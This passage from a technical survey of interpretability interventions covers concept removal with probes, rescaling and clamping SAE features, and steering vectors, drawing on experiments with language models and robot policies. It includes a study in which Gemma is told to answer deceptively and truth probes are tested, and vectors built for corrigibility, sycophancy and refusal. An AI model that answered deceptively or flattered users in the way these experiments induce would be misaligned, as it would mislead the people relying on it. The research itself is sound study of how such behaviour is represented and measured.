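A single direction may not suit every layer either. In Phi-2, Tuomi found that the mean directions at neighbouring layers were nearly parallel (cosine 0.99), but those at layers 6 and 30 had a cosine of 0.24. Belrose and colleagues fit a separate LEACE edit at each layer, and they do so in order because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce.

### The probe's direction and the model's

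INLP takes its directions from trained classifiers, which may use features that have little to do with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. If another feature correlates with the concept on the examples closest to the classifier's boundary, training for the widest margin favors giving that feature some weight, because this moves those examples further from the boundary.

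Suppose an activation's first coordinate represents whether a sentence contains a negation, and the second whether it contradicts an earlier sentence. The two often occur together in the data, so the negation probe has the direction (0.8, 0.6). Projecting out this direction turns (2, 1), a contradiction with a negation, into (0.24, −0.32). The second coordinate has changed sign, so a model that uses only that coordinate now gives the wrong answer. A contradiction without a negation, (−2, 1), becomes (−1.2, 1.6), which the model still gets right. The edit has therefore made the model's answers depend on negation, which the model didn't use before.

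Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept. INLP should have left these classifiers' accuracy unchanged, but a contradiction classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP. A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from this that the classifier relied on negation. A random control doesn't solve the problem, because random directions need not contain the correlated feature. LEACE doesn't either, because the difference in means also includes any feature that correlates with the concept. Balancing the data to remove the correlation would help more.

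In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) reduced such correlations by comparing responses to the same question. They looked for a direction that separates cases where a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects from cases where it doesn't. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction correctly ranked a random pair, one case of each kind, 78% of the time. Projecting it out at every layer reduced the rate of abandoned answers by 4.8 percentage points, about a quarter of the original rate. Projecting out a less accurate direction in Llama-3.1-8B (71%) had no clear effect, and neither did projecting out one in Qwen2.5-1.5B that had failed their accuracy test.

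Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts its causal relevance, which seems to conflict with the results of amnesic probing. But the evidence comes from three models, and the confidence intervals for the two Qwen models overlap (−8.3 to −1.2 and −5.9 to +2.1).

Probes can also mislead researchers about whether a removal worked. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used INLP's classifiers either to remove singular/plural information from BERT's activations or to push the activations to the opposite value. They judged the results with separately trained probes. On a scale where 1 is a complete change, the push scored 1.00 and the removal only 0.33. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is the concept of removal itself, because every English subject has grammatical number. Their probes were never trained on activations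 without it, so the low score may partly reflect how the probes respond to unfamiliar inputs.

*Decodability is Not Causality* separates what a probe uses from what the model uses by breaking the probe's direction into SAE features. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true. They ranked the features at one layer by alignment with a truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

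They then removed three equally large sets of features: ones that ranked high on both lists, ones that ranked high only for the probe, and random ones. This flipped 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0% of the model's answers, respectively, averaged over five resamples. When they selected the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, so the shared features had a smaller advantage. They were likely to have some advantage anyway, because the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on this same answer.

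So both the probe-only features and the probe's direction were relevant to the model. Projecting out the direction flipped 18.1% of answers, while removing 16 shared features flipped 12.1%. The researchers conclude that these features account for about two thirds of the direction's effect. However, removing the shared features changed the probe's output by only about 5%, whereas projecting out the direction removes that output entirely. Much of the shared features' effect therefore probably comes from the parts of their directions that are perpendicular to the probe's, which projecting out the probe's direction leaves in place.

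## Rescaling a feature and clamping it to a fixed value

Projection-out removes everything in an activation that points along a direction. Rescaling and clamping instead change the strength z of one feature, usually an SAE feature, and leave the rest of the activation as it was:

rescaling by α: h′ = h + (α − 1)·z·d

clamping to c: h′ = h + (c − z)·d

Rescaling changes the activation in proportion to z, so it can show what an active feature contributes but not what the feature would do on an input where it is inactive. Clamping sets the feature to the same value whatever the input, so a high clamp changes the activation most where the feature was absent.

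The edits also differ in how much of the feature's variation they keep. In the table, z̄ is the feature's average strength over a set of inputs and σ is its standard deviation.

| Edit | Average strength afterwards | Standard deviation afterwards | Strength where the feature was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling by α (positive) | α·z̄ | α·σ | 0 |
| Adding α | z̄ + α | σ | α |
| Clamping to c | c | 0 | c |

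A clamped feature carries no information about the input. Mean ablation is the special case c = z̄, and any other clamp amounts to mean ablation followed by adding a constant:

c − z = (z̄ − z) + (c − z̄)

If clamping a feature to a high value changes the output, the cause may be the feature's higher average strength, its lost variation, or both. Mean ablation is a useful control because it removes only the variation.

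A clamp can also act on one side only. A cap lowers any strength above c to c, and a floor raises any strength below c to c. The table shows these edits applied to the worked example from the section on response curves, where the output rises from 0 at strength 1 to 6 at strength 4 and a fifth of inputs have the feature at strength 5.

| Edit | Change where z = 5 | Change where z = 0 | Average over all inputs |
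|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling by 0.6 | −2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Cap at 3 | −2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Floor at 3 | 0 | +4 | +3.2 |
| Clamp to 3 | −2 | +4 | +2.8 |

The clamp weakens the feature on some inputs and creates it on others, and the average change of +2.8 does not show the weakening. Rescaling matches the cap here only because every input with the feature has it at strength 5. If some had it at strength 2 and others at 8, a cap at 3 would change only the inputs at 8, while rescaling would change both groups.

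### Rescaling features in robot policies

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* studies five of them with the rescaling operator. Values of α above 1 amplify a feature, and negative values reverse it. The SAEs keep only the 64 strongest features on each token and set the rest to 0, so rescaling cannot activate the others.

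Zeroing a single feature had no effect on the robot's success rate in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. The models differed more under larger edits. At α = −3, editing the part of π0.5 that generates movements lowered success by 84 percentage points, while success in OpenVLA-OFT fell by only 6 points. Success fell by 3 points in SmolVLA at α = 5 and by 68 points in GR00T N1.5 at α = 9.

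We can learn little about the features from these numbers. The researchers describe α = −3 as suppression, but the edit subtracts the feature's contribution four times, once to remove it and three more times to reverse it. A factor of 5 produces an equally large edit in the opposite direction, and a factor of 9 produces one twice as large. The comparison between π0.5 and SmolVLA therefore mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the edit's direction. The researchers suggest that robot control is fragile because it needs sub-millimetre precision and errors build up over the 50 movements that π0.5 plans at a time. But SmolVLA also plans 50 movements at a time, and it tolerated its edit well.

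Equal factors don't produce equal edits either, because the edit grows with z. This matters for the results in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which used the same operator on π0.5 and OpenVLA. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues ranked features in several ways, such as by average activation or by how sharply activation changed at key moments like a grasp. In the movement-generating part of π0.5, zeroing one top-ranked feature reduced success from 96.4% to between 0% and 15.2%, depending on the layer and ranking. Zeroing a random active feature left success between 73.0% and 95.7%.

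Some of this contrast may reflect the size of the edits, since ranking features by average activation selects those whose removal changes the activation most. Size explains less in OpenVLA, where zeroing features with high average activation lowered performance by only 4 to 5 points, while zeroing features that changed at key moments lowered it by 19.

Jin and colleagues controlled for edit size on 20 tasks. They rescaled one SAE feature by 0.6, measured the length of that edit at every step, and made edits of the same length along other directions.

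| Edit in π0.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| SAE feature rescaled by 0.6 | 77.0% |
| Principal component | 79.5% |
| Single coordinate | 83.0% |
| Independent component | 84.0% |
| Random direction | 89.0% |
| Difference in means | 90.5% |

Performance fell by 10 points with the random direction and by 22 with the SAE feature, so an edit of this size does almost half as much damage even along a direction with no known meaning. The principal component, a high-variance direction that can be found without an SAE, gave a result within the margin of error of the SAE feature's. In OpenVLA, none of the edits had a clear effect.

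Weakening a feature is more useful than zeroing it when zeroing stops the robot from succeeding at all. Jin and colleagues tested whether features chosen for one task mattered less on another. Zeroing them would probably have pushed success close to zero on both tasks and hidden any difference, so they used a factor of 0.7 in π0.5. Success fell by 24.0 points on the task they had chosen the features for and by 26.9 on the other, which suggests that the features serve movements common to many tasks.

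### How much a feature contributes to a lift

Success rates don't measure changes in how a robot moves, so Jin and colleagues also measured how high π0.5 lifted a bowl before putting it on a stove. They rescaled one feature by several factors and tested each factor from the same 30 starting positions.

| Factor | Change in maximum lift | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.08 cm | 0 of 30 |
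| 0.5 | −0.46 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.95 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.59 cm | 30 of 30 |

Restoring half of the feature's strength brings back 13.6 cm of lift, but quadrupling that strength adds only about another centimetre. All 30 attempts failed in the first row's condition, so the robot lost the lift along with the rest of the task. That row alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the feature controls 14 cm of lift. The gain at 1.5 is better evidence about lifting because the robot still did the task, but the gain is small (confidence interval 0.43 to 1.46 cm).

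At a factor of 1.5, amplifying the feature raised the bowl 0.95 cm higher than no edit and 2.24 cm higher than amplifying a random feature by the same factor. Amplifying the random feature therefore lowered the lift by about 1.3 cm, which accounts for more than half of the 2.24 cm difference.

Two other features raised the lift by 6.1 and 7.2 cm at the same factor, with no failures. Jin and colleagues screened six features on each of two tasks and highlighted these two because they worked, so the effects are closer to a best case. One of the two came from the random sample, not a ranking.

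They also tested whether the first feature could produce the lift without the instruction. They gave the robot an unrelated instruction that didn't involve handling objects, though the unedited robot still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 attempts. Amplifying the feature lowered the lift by 4.1 cm, which was not clearly different from the effect of amplifying random features. Jin and colleagues therefore don't claim that the feature can induce the motion by itself. But rescaling is a poor test of this, because if the unrelated instruction leaves the feature weak, multiplying it by 1.5 also leaves it weak. Clamping the feature to the strength it has during a normal lift would be a more direct test.

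Each movement also changes what the robot sees next, which changes z and therefore the size of the next edit. In another experiment with π0.5, success was 83.9% when a feature was zeroed for about the last 10 steps of a task, 71.1% when it was zeroed for about the last 30, and 16.7% when it was zeroed throughout. The last figure reflects both the feature's direct contribution at every step and the effect of putting the robot in situations it would not normally reach. The same applies to a language model when its edited output becomes part of its input.

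### Rescaling whole activation vectors

Rescaling can also apply to an entire activation vector. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, used

h′ = (1 + β·w)·h

where w is a number they learned for one place in the network, such as the MLP output at a given layer and token. Setting β to 1 applies the edit, −1 reverses it and 0 switches it off. They trained the numbers towards three goals. The edit should favour the right answer over a wrong one when β is 1 and the wrong one when β is −1, it should otherwise change the model's predictions as little as possible, and it should use few places.

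One task was the naming task from earlier sections. In the other, a prompt contained a false statement, such as that the capital of Germany is Paris, and then a question about the capital. The two candidate answers in this example were Berlin and Paris.

For comparison, they trained a method that adds a freely chosen vector at each place. The two methods were about equally good at switching the answer without disturbing other predictions. The added vectors often worked better on the training prompts, but their performance dropped more on new ones, probably because they have far more parameters. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, editing the residual stream takes 912 parameters with scaling and 1,459,200 with added vectors.

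Scaling also accounted for about 85% of the best trade-offs between switching the answer and keeping the edit small. It has this advantage partly because Stoehr and colleagues measured the size of an edit by counting parameters that differ noticeably from zero. An added vector in GPT-2 XL can use up to 1,600 parameters at a place where scaling uses one.

Multiplying a vector by a number can't give it a new direction, so the success of scaling means that the unedited run must already contain vectors that favour each answer. This is plausible in both tasks, because the naming prompts contain both names, and the capital prompts contain one city while the model has presumably learned the other. Scaling would be much less likely to make the model answer "Madrid".

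A factor for the residual stream needs a different interpretation from one for a single component. Suppose a researcher multiplies the whole stream h at every position by a positive number k. The next block normalises its input, so it receives almost the same vector as before and writes almost the same output o. The stream is then

k·h + o = k·(h + o/k)

Later normalisation removes the outer k as well, so halving the stream has nearly the same effect as doubling what the next block writes. The factor sets the balance between earlier and later computation, so a low value doesn't mean the features in the stream were unimportant. If the researcher scales only some positions, the factor sets this balance separately at each of them. A factor for an MLP or attention output is easier to interpret because it changes only how much that component adds.

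When Stoehr and colleagues also fitted the added vectors several times, the vectors pointed in different directions each time but changed the activation's length in more consistent places. The direction of a fitted vector is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents the answer. Stoehr and colleagues caution that an effective edit doesn't prove where a computation happens, since an edit elsewhere may work equally well.

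### Clamping features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known clamping experiments are those of Templeton and colleagues, who expressed the clamped value as a multiple of the feature's highest observed activation.

| Feature | Clamped value | Prompt | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 × maximum | Feature inactive | The model claims to be the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 × maximum | Feature inactive | The model mentions a bridge that it otherwise would not |
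| Errors in code | 3 × maximum | Correct code | The model predicts an error message |
| Errors in code | −5 × maximum | Code with a misspelt variable | The model predicts the result that correct code would give |
| Addition | 5 × maximum | Code that multiplies 1 by 2 | The model answers 3 and describes the function as a sum |

Rescaling could not have produced the first two effects, because the features were inactive. On code without errors or addition, the error and addition features would also have little or no activation to amplify.

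These results support Templeton and colleagues' interpretations of the features. The researchers had based each interpretation only on inputs that activate the feature, and clamping the feature then had a matching effect on inputs that don't activate it. The addition result is especially specific because the model gave the answer that addition would produce, whereas a vague association with arithmetic might have made it talk about sums.

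These results are also single examples, at strengths that the model did not reach on the observed text. They show what later layers can do with a very strong signal along d, but not what the feature does at its normal strength. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and clamping it to 10 times its observed maximum does not show what those weak activations do.

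The negative clamp comes closest to removing the feature, but it sets the feature far below zero. Unlike rescaling by −5, it also acts on tokens where the feature is inactive, including those before the error. In a variation of this test, the prompt ended with a marker for a new line of code, and the model rewrote the function without the error. Templeton and colleagues describe this behaviour as sensitive to the details of the prompt.

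### Clamping compared with adding

At such high values, clamping is almost the same edit as adding a vector. If M is the feature's highest observed activation, a clamp at 10M adds between 9M and 10M along d on any token whose activation is within the observed range. Adding 10M·d to every token differs from this by at most a tenth, and only where the feature is already active. A large difference between the two methods would have to come from something else, such as the chosen strengths or the tokens edited. The methods differ much more at ordinary strengths, because a clamp at M adds M where the feature is absent and nothing where it is already at its maximum.

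A fair comparison also needs a well-chosen strength for each method. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that added vectors are sensitive to their coefficient, which researchers usually select separately for each vector by generating hundreds of responses. Bao and colleagues use AxBench, a benchmark in which the model must work a concept into its response while following the instruction. A clamp that makes a model claim to be a bridge would do well on the first requirement but perhaps not on the second. If a researcher tuned the added vector's coefficient but used a standard value for the clamp, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of the tuning.

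One experiment in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* comes close to a direct comparison, although it edits whole activations instead of single features. The researchers replaced a robot's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, in scenes where several tasks were possible. They then tried to make the robot do a chosen task by editing the activations at the instruction's tokens in one of three ways. The first set each activation to its average under the true instruction, which amounts to clamping every coordinate. The second added the average difference between the true instruction and the filler, separately at each position. The third added the same direction at every position. The table shows how often the robot completed the chosen task.

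| Edit | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 |
| True instruction, no edit | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 |
| Set to the average under the true instruction | 137 of 150 | 44 of 50 | – | – |
| Add the difference at each position | – | 26 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 |
| Add one direction at all positions | 113 of 150 | 0 of 150 | – | – |
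| Add a random direction of the same size | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 |

Both of the first two edits have results for SmolVLA, where setting the activations worked better than adding the difference (44 successes against 26). If h is the activation under the filler, the edits give

setting: mean under the true instruction

adding: mean under the true instruction + (h − mean under the filler)

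Adding and setting would be identical if the filler always produced the same activation at a given position. Adding keeps what is specific to the current run, which may have interfered with the goal. But the averages came from only three runs per condition, and adding uses two averages while setting uses one, so sampling error could also explain part of the gap.

The difference between π0.5 and SmolVLA in the single-direction row has more to do with the models. In π0.5, one direction shared by all positions selects the task most of the time. In SmolVLA, the single direction didn't work at any strength, but the position-specific difference did work, so SmolVLA seems to represent the goal differently at each position. A researcher who tried only the single direction might conclude that SmolVLA's instruction tokens don't influence the goal. In a fifth model, OpenVLA-OFT, adding the difference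 at each position barely helped (8 of 30, versus 6 of 30 for the unedited filler).

These edits supply a goal where none is present. The researchers didn't test whether the same edits could override a competing instruction. Rescaling wouldn't suit the experiment because the filler gives the model no goal to amplify.

### Features that oscillate

Scaling, adding and clamping can all fail on a feature even when a different edit works. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, studied a neural network that predicts how a fluid flows past a cylinder. Vortices form behind the cylinder at regular intervals, and such a network can predict the right vortices at the wrong time. They tried to shift the predicted flow by eight frames, about a third of a cycle, by editing SAE features.

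Suppose a feature follows the rhythm of the flow, with z = b + A·cos(ωt) at time t. The three standard edits give

scaling: α·b + α·A·cos(ωt)

adding k: b + k + A·cos(ωt)

clamping: c

Scaling changes the height of the peaks, adding moves the whole curve up or down, and clamping flattens it. Only scaling by a negative factor changes when the peaks occur, because it turns peaks into troughs, which is a shift of half a cycle.

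Hu and colleagues instead looked for pairs of features with the same rhythm but a quarter of a cycle apart, like a cosine and a sine. Rotating such a pair by an angle φ shifts it in time:

cos φ·cos(ωt) − sin φ·sin(ωt) = cos(ωt + φ)

They let the angle vary smoothly over 120 frames. They also applied the rotation to principal components and to the network's raw activations, and tried the three standard edits on ten strongly oscillating SAE features. The table shows how much each edit reduced the squared error relative to the shifted flow.

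| Edit | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Rotating pairs of SAE features | 26.1% |
| Rotating pairs of principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotating pairs of raw coordinates | 4.1% |
| Adding a constant to SAE features | 0.0% |
| Scaling SAE features | −118.6% |
| Clamping SAE features | −494.1% |

Scaling more than doubled the error, and clamping made it almost six times as large. Hu and colleagues conclude that static edits don't transfer to this setting. The algebra supports this conclusion, but the size of the failures depends partly on how they chose the edits. They optimised the factor, the constant and the clamped value. A factor of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged and would score 0%, so −118.6% can't be the best score for scaling. Clamping has no such neutral setting, because any fixed value stops the oscillation.

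The rotation also had more freedom, with eight adjustable numbers for each of four to eight pairs, while the standard edits used one number per feature. Hu and colleagues tried 15 configurations for each kind of rotation and reported the best one's result on the same flow they used to choose it. Most importantly, only the rotation could change over time. An edit whose constant could vary freely from frame to frame could also reproduce a shifted oscillation, so the experiment doesn't show that rotation is the only edit that would work.

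A researcher who used only one of the standard edits could reach opposite conclusions about the same ten features, depending on the edit. Adding a constant has no effect, which makes the features look irrelevant to the flow, while clamping does so much damage that they look essential. The damage from clamping is evidence that the network relies on the features, but it could come from losing their rhythm or from a badly chosen value. The null result from adding is weak evidence about the features, since no constant could have produced the shift. Rotation gives the best evidence that the features' timing affects the timing of the predicted flow, but the effect is modest. The typical error fell from 1.15 to 0.99 times the typical size of the target values, and predicting zero everywhere would score 1 by that measure.

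## Adding a steering vector

Additive steering makes the same change to every activation:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers often build the steering vector v with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which takes a difference of means. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) uses CAA to build a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction.

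1. Collect multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't.
2. Run the model on each question twice, once with each answer's letter appended.
3. Save the activation at the letter in one layer, and subtract the activation without the behaviour from the one with it.
4. Average these differences over all questions.

The subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share, such as their topic. Averaging removes what is specific to individual questions. For example, differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0). Averaging can also cancel most of the vector if the differences point in conflicting directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that individual differences had similar lengths across datasets, but their averages had very different lengths because of this cancellation. Yet across the 50 behaviours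 in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the distance between positive and negative activations did not predict how well steering worked.

If adding v makes a model flatter its users, the model may represent flattery along v and use this direction whenever it flatters someone. But the effect could also come from the size of the edit, from another difference between the two sets of prompts, or from a route through the network that the model doesn't normally use.

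### Comparisons with other directions

To control for size, researchers compare v with random vectors of the same norm. *Angular Steering* (2025) applies the same idea to a method that rotates activations within a plane. Rotating within planes built from two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built CAA vectors for seven behaviours in four models with 7–8 billion parameters. Over 109 steering settings, the vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction. Three controls produced average shifts close to zero: random vectors of the same norm, vectors rebuilt after swapping the two sides of each prompt pair at random, and random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vector did.

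This last control is useful because vectors of equal norm need not be equally disruptive. The usual measure of disruption is the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities with and without the edit. For a small edit of size c along a unit vector v, it is about

½·c²·vᵀFv

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, equal disruption requires half the norm.

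*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen3-14B against 320 random directions matched for KL divergence. The vector raised the logit difference in favour of the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23. No random direction raised it as much, but the average increase was 1.12. Since a random direction is as likely as its opposite, a linear response would give an average near zero. The 1.12 must therefore come from curvature in the response, so disturbing this model at random tends to make it look less sycophantic.

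This generic part was small for v itself. Subtracting v lowered the logit difference by 3.90, so 4.07 of the original effect reverses with the vector's sign and 0.17 does not. Testing the opposite vector takes little compute, and testing random directions can't replace it.

Luo and colleagues also found a weakness in the control that swaps prompt pairs at random. The rebuilt vectors often still resembled v or its opposite. A quarter of them had a cosine with v above 0.5, and the four that outperformed v all had cosines above 0.80. Even if many of these vectors steer well, we would expect an average effect near zero, as in Raj's experiment, because the effects of vectors that resemble v cancel the effects of those that resemble its opposite. The spread of the effects is therefore more informative than their average.

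Outperforming random directions also doesn't show that v is the right direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to v. In the same experiment, directions with a cosine similarity to v of about 0.3 produced 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 produced 85%. These figures pool several kinds of vector for one behaviour at one layer, so the exact percentages may differ for other behaviours and layers.

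### What else differs between the prompts

A vector can pass these controls and still carry something other than the concept. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built CAA vectors from questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. Taboo was always answer A, normal B and expected C. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters in the test questions.

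With the original letters, steering raised the target answer's score by 4.63 relative to the answer it steered away from, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same norm. Under the five other assignments of letters to answers, the effect ranged from −0.97 to 2.18 for the target answer and from 3.00 to 4.13 for whichever answer now had the target's old letter. When X, Y and Z replaced A, B and C, a vector built to favour C tended to favour Z. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared norm retained 96.3% of the letter effect.

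A researcher who used only the original letters would have concluded that the vectors control the model's judgement of social norms. Randomising the letters when building the vector, as Mayne and colleagues do, should remove much of this problem. The problem also varies by task, since the effects of vectors built from another dataset of moral judgements depended more on the meaning of the answers than on their letters.

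Luo and colleagues looked for a different confound in their sycophancy vectors. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They tested two models with two scoring methods, which gave four cases. When the user was wrong, steering raised the score of the correct answer in all four cases, but when the user was right, it lowered that score in three of them. In those three cases, the vector seems to have made the model oppose the user whether the user was right or wrong. If they had tested only prompts with mistaken users, all four cases would have looked like successes.

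The result also depended on how the output was measured. DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed this pattern of opposition under both scoring methods. But human raters who judged its written responses found that steering made it state the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, and no less often when the user was right.

### Writing a state that the model computes from

A stricter test is whether later layers use the edited activation as they would use the concept itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* introduces a task in which this question has a definite answer. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write the state after each move. One part of the state, the hidden bit, depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to track it.

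At the token for the current hidden bit, the researchers applied the edit

h′ = h + P(μ_new − μ_old)

where μ_old is the average activation in the current state, μ_new is the average in the state with the opposite bit, and P keeps only the part of the difference inside a 16-dimensional subspace. The written token stayed the same. This is also an added difference of means, but its size matches the natural difference between two states.

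The next move either flips the hidden bit or leaves it alone. Suppose the bit is 1 and the edit changes it to 0. The model should then predict 1 if the next move flips the bit and 0 if it doesn't. A vector that favoured one answer regardless of the move would fail in one of these cases.

The researchers used two versions of the task, with different rules for how moves change the bit. The model's prediction matched the next move applied to the edited state 80% of the time in one version and 91% in the other. With edits in random or perpendicular subspaces of the same dimension, it matched about 2% of the time. Changing the next move changed the prediction accordingly. When the researchers inserted an activation from another run in which a different next state had followed, the model applied the current move in 80% and 90% of cases instead of repeating what happened in that run.

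The experiment worked even better in Mistral-7B, with 93% and 94% agreement. It failed in models trained only on final states, where agreement stayed near chance even though a probe could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token. The result therefore shows that an additive edit can change a state the model computes from, in models trained to write that state down. It leaves open whether ordinary steering vectors work this way.

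### Function vectors and the model's own activations

Function vectors are steering vectors made from the average outputs of a few attention heads that matter for a task. In the first version of the state task, a function vector produced the target state in 64% of new cases. This behaviour was similar to the result of editing the hidden bit, but the function vector changed the activation very differently. The change it made was 2.2 times as long as the edit, and at most 13% of the change's squared norm lay in the subspace the edit used.

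They then used two ordinary tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt gave ten examples and then a new word. In the shuffled version, the answers were swapped among the examples, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Every edit started from the shuffled prompt and changed the model's activations at the last token.

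The reference edit replaced that token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and all later layers. It produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts in each model. The table shows how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong answer, as a share of the reference edit's gain.

| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
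| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation from the correct prompt, at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Correct-minus-shuffled difference, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average of such differences on other prompts, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

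The natural size is the distance between the model's activations on the correct and shuffled prompts, which was typically 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The full function vector was 77 times as long as this in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The last four edits had the same norm as the full function vector.

The full-size vectors changed the answers, but the model's own activation from the correct prompt had almost no effect at the same place. Steering therefore succeeded without recreating the activation the model has there when it does the task. One likely reason is that the function vectors came from heads in later layers than the ones where the researchers added them. In the earlier layers, the activation may not yet represent the task, or the information may be at other tokens, whose activations still came from the shuffled prompt.

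The weak effect at natural size is consistent with a response proportional to the size of the edit. A proportional response would be 0.544/77 = 0.007 in Qwen, which matches the measurement, and 0.824/26 = 0.032 in Llama, which is within the measurement's margin of error. The direction may therefore work equally well per unit of length at both sizes, but a change of natural size along it is too small to matter at this layer.

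The controls with equal norm led to opposite conclusions in the two models. In Llama, only the past-tense function vector had a clear positive effect. In Qwen, the function vector for a different task worked at least as well, so the past-tense vector's success there is little evidence of an effect specific to the past tense. A random direction had a much weaker effect in Qwen, so a researcher who compared the past-tense vector only with random directions would have called it specific.

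Two further tests are evidence against other simple explanations. In the first, subtracting the vector a few layers after adding it removed the task-specific effect in all 14 cases, unless the subtraction came late in the network. If the vector had quickly set up a lasting internal representation of the task, the effect should have remained. In the second, the researchers gave the two possible answers arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. The unedited models usually followed the new assignment, but the steering effect did not reverse, so the vector doesn't act as a general signal for "the correct answer".

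The researchers tested each model on one task and at one layer, choosing both because steering worked well there. Since the task, layer and coefficient all differ between the two models, the contrast in specificity may not reflect a general difference between Qwen and Llama. The researchers also edited only the last token, so the results don't rule out that the vector recreates a natural state elsewhere or in later layers.

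### What the vector is added to

A vector's effect on individual features depends on what the activation already contains. Mayne and colleagues looked at SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that were active on the prompts used to build their corrigibility vector. Of these, 51.2% were stronger on the negative prompts, which suggests that the vector works as much by weakening features as by strengthening them.

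Running the steering vector itself through the SAE doesn't show when the vector points away from a feature, because SAE strengths are never negative. For example, feature 14004 was strong on negative prompts and inactive on positive ones, so the vector points away from it. The SAE gave this feature a strength of zero and instead activated feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt. The two features point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.82).

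Suppose v is −3 times the direction of feature 14004. On an input where this feature has strength 5, adding v lowers it to 2. On an input where it has strength 0, it cannot go any lower, and adding v moves the activation about 2.5 units along the direction of feature 3517, which may activate that feature. A researcher who tests v only on inputs where feature 14004 is inactive could conclude that v adds one property, although v mainly removes another when feature 14004 is active.

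This use of an SAE also has a simpler problem. The encoder's constants offset a large constant part of the activations, but the subtraction that produces v has already removed that part. The most active feature had a strength of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for a vector of zeros, so the decomposition mostly reflected the encoder's constants. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the feature strengths, which allows negative values.

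The later layers also shape the vector's effect. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that control refusal in *What Drives Representation Steering?*. In an attention head, one circuit determines which tokens the head reads from and another determines what it copies from them. Freezing the first circuit during steering reduced performance by only 8.83%, so the vectors acted mainly through what the heads copied. The steered output of the second circuit sometimes contained recognisable concepts even when the vector did not.

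### Many vectors for one behaviour

If the output measure is a single number with gradient g, a small edit changes it by α·(g·v), so any two vectors with the same g·v have the same effect. With g = (1, 0), for example, both (2, 0) and (2, 5) raise the measure by 2α. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, v could change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the measure.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) extends this argument to all output logits. To a first approximation, steering changes them by αJv, where J is the matrix of their slopes. Adding to v any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 does not alter this change. If such vectors exist, no behavioural test at these small sizes can identify one steering vector as the model's own.

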